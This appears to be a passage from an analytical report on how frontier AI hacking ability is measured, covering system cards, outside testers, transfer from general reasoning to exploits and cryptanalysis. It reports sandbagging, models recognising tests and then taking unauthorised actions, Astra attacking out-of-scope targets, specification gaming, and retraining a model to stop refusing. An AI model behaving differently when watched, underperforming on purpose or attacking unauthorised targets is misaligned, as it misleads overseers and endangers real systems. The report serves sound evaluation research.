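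High scores leave less room for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and a model that scores 100% on ExploitBench is not sandbagging on that test. Sandbagging is therefore a bigger concern for a model that narrowly misses a threshold than for Astra, which OpenAI already rates at its highest level.

### Models that know they are being tested

A model can also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested, even if it isn't trying to hide its ability. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that at a very high reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at maximum effort. In simulations based on ordinary coding work at OpenAI, the rate was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol.

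These figures cover only what the models wrote down. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text and found cases in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 appeared to recognise a test without mentioning it. In some of these cases the model behaved well anyway, but in others it seemed to conclude that the setting was fake and then took an unauthorised action.

A model's awareness that it is being tested probably has little effect on its scores on most exploit benchmarks. A task that asks for a flag is obviously a test, and knowing this may even help the model, because it suggests that a solution exists. Awareness is a more serious problem in tests of what a model would choose to do. The model may look safer than it is if it behaves well because it expects to be graded, or more dangerous than it is if it behaves badly because it thinks no real person can get hurt.

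AISI could not separate these effects in its simulated supply-chain attacks. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes identified real inaccuracies in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do to a real project. But models in earlier incidents wrongly decided that parts of a real environment were simulated, so a model that believes a target is fake could still harm a real one.

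### Comparing one card with another

Developers replace benchmarks as models master them, which makes progress hard to follow from one system card to the next. A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. For Astra's card, OpenAI adjusted ExploitBench's scoring and updated the software that runs it, which slightly raised scores overall. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it originally tested.

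Scores are even harder to compare between companies. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an online article about the model's launch, lists ExploitGym scores of 42.4% for Astra and 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. Part of the gap could come from the different limits the two companies set on this benchmark. Anthropic also publishes no cyber scores for Fable 5.1, whose classifiers pass such tasks to an older model, so the 30.4% is presumably the score of the same underlying model without those classifiers.

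The same article gives Astra 39.0% on OpenAI's refreshed version of ExploitBench. Nobody can tell how much of the drop from 100% is due to contamination without scores for both sets of flaws on the same measure. The original score combines five attempts and gives partial credit, while OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of achieving code execution.

Some developers publish no test results to compare. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, reviewed what eight developers had disclosed about their tests. The table summarises its findings on cyber risk.

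| Developer and model | Cyber tests disclosed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CyberGym, Cybench, 23 private challenges made with Irregular, and simulated networks of 25–50 machines |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Hacking puzzles, a cyber range and outside tests by Pattern Labs |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hacking puzzles at three levels and challenges on key skills |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Cybench and a test of cyber knowledge |
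| Meta, Llama 4 | General areas of testing, without named benchmarks |
| DeepSeek, R1; Z.ai, GLM-4.6; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None |

The review is more useful for showing who discloses tests than for judging the tests' quality. It marks cyber risk as covered for both xAI and Anthropic, although a knowledge test and some puzzles reveal much less than an attack on a simulated network. It has also dated quickly, since of the cyber tests it lists for OpenAI and Anthropic, only the outside challenges from Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) still appear among the capability results in the two companies' September 2026 cards. Dropping the other tests was reasonable because saturated tests had stopped being informative, but it leaves most of these skills without a published series of scores from 2025 to Astra or Mythos 5.1.

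### How independent the outside testers are

Developers decide which tests to run and how much to spend on testing. Outside testers can check the results, but they depend on the developer for access, time and information. Anthropic's June card includes cyber capability results from AISI, but the capability results for Mythos 5.1 in the September card all come from Anthropic. In the Astra card, Irregular provides the outside cyber capability tests, and AISI's contributions concern the model's behaviour and how easily people can monitor it.

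Outside testers often had short or incomplete access. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, including two days of high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour but does not regard them as substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and Astra was often aware of being tested. AISI could not complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra during long tasks. OpenAI reports that AISI also found up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing in long simulated cyber tasks.

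Limits on time and access mostly cause testers to miss abilities and faults that they would find with months of full access, so a reassuring result from outside testers is weaker evidence than an alarming one. The developer's own staff have the best access but also the most to gain from a favourable result. Giving outside testers the same access as staff, and more time, would reduce both problems.

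METR tried to find the limits of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, many of them about AI research rather than hacking, but could not set an upper bound on the model's ability from those tasks alone. More time would not be enough to fix this without harder tests. In the report that Anthropic published, METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR became more confident about the upper limit, partly because of a source it could not disclose. Readers of the card therefore have to trust METR's judgement on that point, as they have to trust Anthropic's on its own tests.

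## Whether general reasoning ability carries over to hacking

Even an accurate score measures only how well a model hacks, not where the skill came from. If the skill comes mostly from special training, a company can leave that training out. If it comes with better reasoning and programming, every company that builds a strong general model will also have built a model that can hack well, even if it didn't intend to.

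When general reasoning ability carries over to hacking, researchers call it "transfer". Even if skill at mathematics and programming raises a model's scores on hacking tests, the model might still fail against real, defended targets. Whether it is willing to hack is a separate question.

### Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues make the best-known claim that general reasoning ability carries over to hacking. They write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws, and that these abilities came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They add that the same improvements made the model better at patching flaws.

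A general improvement could produce a sudden jump in hacking success because an exploit is a chain of steps that must all succeed. On Firefox 147, the success rate rose from 0.8% for Opus 4.6 to 72.4% for Mythos Preview. If an exploit took ten independent steps, the success rate per step would have had to rise from about 62% to 97%. The failure rate per step would still have had to fall twelvefold, so the chain explains only part of the jump. But if the model could try each step three times, the failure rate per try would only have had to fall from about 73% to 32%. Getting better at noticing and correcting mistakes, a general skill, could plausibly do that.

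The word "explicitly" leaves room for indirect training in hacking. Code that developers collect for training comes with bug reports, security patches and explanations of old flaws, and a model that practises fixing programs also practises finding their flaws. Anthropic could have left out every task labelled as hacking and still have taught much of the skill. Outsiders would need a breakdown of the training data to judge how much.

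### Thinking switched on and off

Testing the same model with and without reasoning removes some of this uncertainty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that Qwen-3-32b's success rate on the same capture-the-flag tasks rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when its thinking mode was turned on. QwQ-32b, a reasoning model, solved 10.0%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary model built on the same base model.

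These percentages are consistent with a set of 40 tasks, which would mean Qwen-3-32b solved two tasks without thinking and seven with it. The sample is small and the models are weak ones from mid-2025, but both comparisons point the same way. The first is better evidence because it holds the model's weights fixed. But the developer had to train the thinking mode, and that training may have included security puzzles.

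The same study found that 83 of 90 successes came with the first flag the model submitted, although it could submit three. According to the study, this suggests that the models rarely corrected themselves. This is weak evidence, since a model can abandon several wrong ideas before it submits a flag.

Meta's test results for four downloadable models, published in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, allow a rougher comparison between security knowledge and problem-solving.

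| Model | Cyber knowledge questions | Cybench puzzles solved | Average steps on practice machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 | 53.7% |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 of 40 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 | 41.9% |

The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b solved the most Cybench puzzles despite scoring lowest on knowledge, while Maverick, which is not a reasoning model, scored highest on knowledge and solved the fewest. The order nearly reverses on the practice machines, perhaps because Meta gave the models the answer to any step they failed, so they needed less planning. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and their Cybench results differ by only a few puzzles.

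Code World Model is also a small test of whether programming skill transfers to hacking. Meta built it for coding, and it competes with larger models on software engineering tasks. With 32 billion parameters, it solved as many puzzles as Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion. But it solved just one of Meta's 12 private exploit-building challenges. Meta found that all four models struggled with long sequences of steps in these challenges, guessed when they should have used a debugger, and could not go beyond well-documented techniques.

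### OpenAI's attempt to train a better hacker

OpenAI tested the opposite route by adding hacking practice to a model that already had general training. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, it wanted to know how dangerous someone could make the model by retraining it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, who could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch. They took that attacker's role, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software and the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss at its highest reasoning effort.

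They trained one version to stop refusing. They then trained the model in hacking on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which were the high-school and collegiate levels of OpenAI's collection and some challenges without a level. The model worked at a command line with security tools installed, and could browse the web. Since people post solutions to public challenges, the team had o3 list sites that carried solutions and blocked those sites. They kept the professional challenges for the final test and used Cybench to decide when to stop training.

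The training had very little effect. Scores on professional puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below those of o3, which OpenAI rated below High. On five simulated networks, four of which OpenAI classed as easy, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues also tried other methods. They had gpt-oss imitate successful solutions by a precursor of o3, and had it propose several next steps and choose the best. No method added more than four percentage points. To estimate what sheer repetition could achieve, they fitted the share of professional puzzles solved at least once in *k* attempts to

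1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

This is the earlier formula for repeated attempts, with an added term, α, for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75%, far too many for an attacker who has to stay hidden.

Retraining had raised some biology scores a lot, mainly because the model stopped refusing and learned to use the web better. Neither change could help much with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cyber tests, and even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most of the remaining failures weren't specific to security. The model wasted time on long-running commands, misread tool output, overlooked hints and gave up too early on good ideas.

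This is fairly good evidence that general ability was the bottleneck for gpt-oss. It fits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's large gain on OpenAI's puzzles three months later, which OpenAI credited largely to a general method for working past the context window limit.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the effects of hacking training in general. It used only 264 puzzles, none of which involved a real zero-day. OpenAI had also already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks. If those included security problems, the model may have learned little new from the extra puzzles. Refusals may also have affected the results slightly more than OpenAI thought. Meta saw the released gpt-oss-120b answer some Cybench puzzles with general advice instead of acting, and suspected "soft refusals".

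Specialised training did better in a project that tested knowledge and classification. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), a security model with 8 billion parameters was competitive with much larger ones, scoring 75.3% on one test of tracing flaws to their underlying type. This result is compatible with OpenAI's, because a small model can learn to name a flaw without gaining the persistence to exploit it.

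### Cryptography as a direct case

Most hacking tests involve exploiting programmers' mistakes. Cryptanalysis attacks the mathematics of a cryptographic system, so correctly written software doesn't protect against it. It is the closest thing to a direct test of whether mathematical ability carries over to hacking.

RSA, a widely used method of encrypting and signing data, shows the connection. Its public key contains a number *N*, the product of two secret primes, and a public exponent *e*. As *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains, anyone who can factor *N* into *p* and *q* can calculate the private exponent *d* from

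*d* · *e* ≡ 1 (mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1))

With the toy primes 3 and 11, *N* is 33 and (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is 20. If *e* is 3, then *d* is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Real keys are safe only because nobody knows how to factor numbers hundreds of digits long with a practical amount of computing.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that Mythos Preview found. The first weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had used before. The attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover the smallest key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The person supervising the model had studied theoretical computer science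 but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management.

The second attack is on a seven-round version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, which normally scrambles data in ten rounds. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best on that version, but it still requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which is impossible in practice. Neither result affects any system in use. Anthropic connects both results to Claude's research-level mathematics, and they are good evidence for that connection because the hard part of each was a mathematical idea.

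Programming skill has also transferred, less surprisingly. In September 2026, a team at the coding company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, in about three weeks with software that its AI coding system built and ran. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts the computing cost at about $400,000. The AI used the standard algorithm, but its engineering made the attack cheaper. The paper estimates that a 1024-bit key would now cost about $30 million to factor, while a 2048-bit key, the recommended size, remains about 10¹¹ times beyond reach.

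Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures and factor keys with less computation for the 1024-bit RSA keys that some older systems still use, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that the computation required fell by a factor of 3.5 and that one forgery takes about four billion queries. At a thousand queries a second, that would take 46 days.

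Anthropic (2026) disclosed the most serious finding, which is also the hardest to assess, in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical flaws in cryptography that internet security depends on. The flaws do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both still plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had planned.

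The companies are withholding the methods and exact timeline, for good reason, so readers can't tell how much the researchers contributed or whether either model had special training in cryptography. The statement is strong evidence that frontier models can help find weaknesses in cryptography people rely on, but much weaker evidence that general reasoning alone was enough.

Cryptanalysis may also be an unusually easy case for transfer, because it gives much better feedback than evading detection does. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) argues that it suits AI better than any other mathematical or engineering science, because the goals are exact and a program can check a proposed attack immediately. That is a little too strong, since some attacks are hard to check. According to the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), anyone can verify an attack like the one on HAWK by running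 it, but a subtle speed-up like the one on AES needs experts. At Anthropic, two researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES attack was correct.

Models still have limits even in cryptanalysis. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) includes a test based on a recently published attack on AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. Every model that succeeded used an elementary method. Several moved towards the deeper algebra of the published attack but got stuck at the obstacle that the attack was designed to overcome. Whether a correct approach led to a solution often depended on programming. Models that wrote their own compact solver succeeded, while those that used a general mathematics package ran out of memory or time.

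### Where the gains are uneven

Hacking skills have improved at different rates, which suggests that hacking is not simply general ability applied to security. Mythos Preview improved far more at building exploits than at finding flaws. It took full control of ten programs in Anthropic's early OSS-Fuzz test, where Opus 4.6 had taken full control of none. Astra's exploit scores rose sharply while its evasion scores barely changed.

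Hacking scores also differ between developers. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, Epoch AI lists 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8, but 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, which are both capable general models. Some of this gap could come from how the models were tested. The test gives no credit for incomplete attacks, even if a model regularly gets most of the way, and the developers tested their models at different times.

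Either transfer from general reasoning or targeted training could explain why models are better at building exploits than at evasion. Mathematics and programming teach a model to propose something, check it and try again. That habit should help much more with exploits, which either work or crash, than with evasion, which gives little feedback. But reinforcement learning needs a score, and a developer can score an exploit automatically far more easily than it can score stealth, so a company that secretly trained its model to hack would probably see the same gap.

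### Why rising scores cannot settle the question

Suppose a model's hacking score *S* depends on its general ability *G* and on the amount of hacking practice *C* in its training. From one model to the next,

Δ*S* = *a*Δ*G* + *b*Δ*C*

Outsiders can measure Δ*S* and roughly estimate Δ*G*, but developers rarely disclose Δ*C*. The same result could therefore come from a large *a* with no hacking practice or a small *a* with a lot of practice. Observing more models doesn't help distinguish these cases if *G* and *C* rise together, as they would if a company expanded all its training at once.

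Correlating general scores with hacking scores has a related weakness, because both rise over time. The standard correction removes the part of the correlation that release dates explain:

*r* = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓₜ*r*ᵧₜ) / √((1 − *r*ₓₜ²)(1 − *r*ᵧₜ²))

If general scores and hacking scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with release date, correcting for the date reduces a correlation of 0.81 between them to zero, and one of 0.90 to 0.47. Epoch AI's index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks would be a good starting point for a study that makes this correction, but its review plots the index against release dates, not general ability. Even a high corrected correlation could arise because the companies with the best general training also do the most hacking training.

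A developer could separate the two experimentally by making four versions of one partly trained model, each with the same amount of further training. The scores below are invented.

| | No hacking practice | Hacking practice |
|---|---|---|
| Little mathematics and coding | 10% | 20% |
| A lot of mathematics and coding | 40% | 70% |

In this example, general training alone adds 30 points and hacking practice alone adds 10. Together they add 60, which is 20 more than the sum of their separate effects, so each would make the other more effective. Wallace and colleagues in effect compared only the two versions in the bottom row and found almost no difference. Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview is about the left-hand column.

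The left-hand column is the harder one to build because the developer must keep security material out of the training data. The gpt-oss study offers a partial precedent. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had the full amount and similar general scores. A comparable study of security would need to remove much more than half. It would also face a problem that biology does not have, because every ordinary fix for a memory error also teaches the model something about memory errors.

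To avoid the faults in existing tests, the study should use tasks that are private or newer than the training data, models that do not refuse, and a budget large enough that the models stop because they are stuck. Distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 40% one with reasonable confidence takes about 360 tasks per version. The developer should train each version more than once, because reinforcement learning can produce different results from the same starting point. A small model would be cheaper and safer to use, but it might score zero everywhere, as gpt-oss did on the simulated networks, and then the experiment would show nothing. Until someone runs such a study, developers could at least publish what share of their training tasks involve security.

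### From solving problems to breaking into defended systems

Reasoning skill that helps a model on a hacking benchmark may not help it against a real target. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on 50 private puzzles from Irregular and treats success on them as necessary but not sufficient evidence of real-world danger.

Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, which makes reliable exploits valuable to those who buy and sell them. Having only one chance matters less for a target such as a browser, which an attacker can copy and practise on until the exploit works every time.

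That may be why the skill has carried over to hardened software sooner than to monitored networks. Cheng and colleagues write that the best models of February 2026 could barely build exploits in simulations with most defences turned off, whereas Mythos Preview builds complete exploits for widely used programs. By September, Astra had escaped the sandbox of an official browser release without ideas from humans, although it solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges. There is a similar gap in cryptography between solving the problem and breaking the system, since the attack on AES does not break the full cipher and the DeepMind forgery needs billions of queries.

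### Ability without willingness, and the reverse

More capable models were not consistently more willing to attack in Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests. Mythos 5.1 is stronger than both Opus 5 and Mythos Preview, but on Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests, it refused more often than Opus 5 and less often than Mythos Preview. In OpenAI's decoy test, Astra never went after forbidden targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a much weaker hacker, did so in more than half of its runs.

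Better evidence comes from changing one model's willingness while leaving its ability alone. Retraining brought gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero but left its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, intact. Instructions alone can also change willingness. In AISI's simulation, Astra almost stopped attacking outside targets when given more explicit instructions, although it was equally capable.

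More reasoning also has mixed effects on willingness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models exploit a loophole in a task instead of doing it as intended. All six models did so more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models exploited loopholes at least as often without reasoning as with it. In one setting, a simulated sales job, extra reasoning made the Claude models exploit loopholes less often and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often.

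A model can also make little effort on a task because it judges the task hopeless. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve the attacks on AES, Claude declined to look seriously because, it said, nobody could do better against the most studied cipher in existence. After a researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems too early, Claude redesigned its search. An evaluator who accepted the first answer would have recorded that Claude could not improve the attacks.

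A developer can reduce a model's willingness to hack without reducing its ability, or the reverse, though a weak model cannot carry out a difficult attack however willing it is. This is useful for models that stay on the company's servers, and Anthropic and OpenAI are now adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. It is much less useful once anyone can download the model, because users can retrain it to remove the refusals, which leaves the skill in place.
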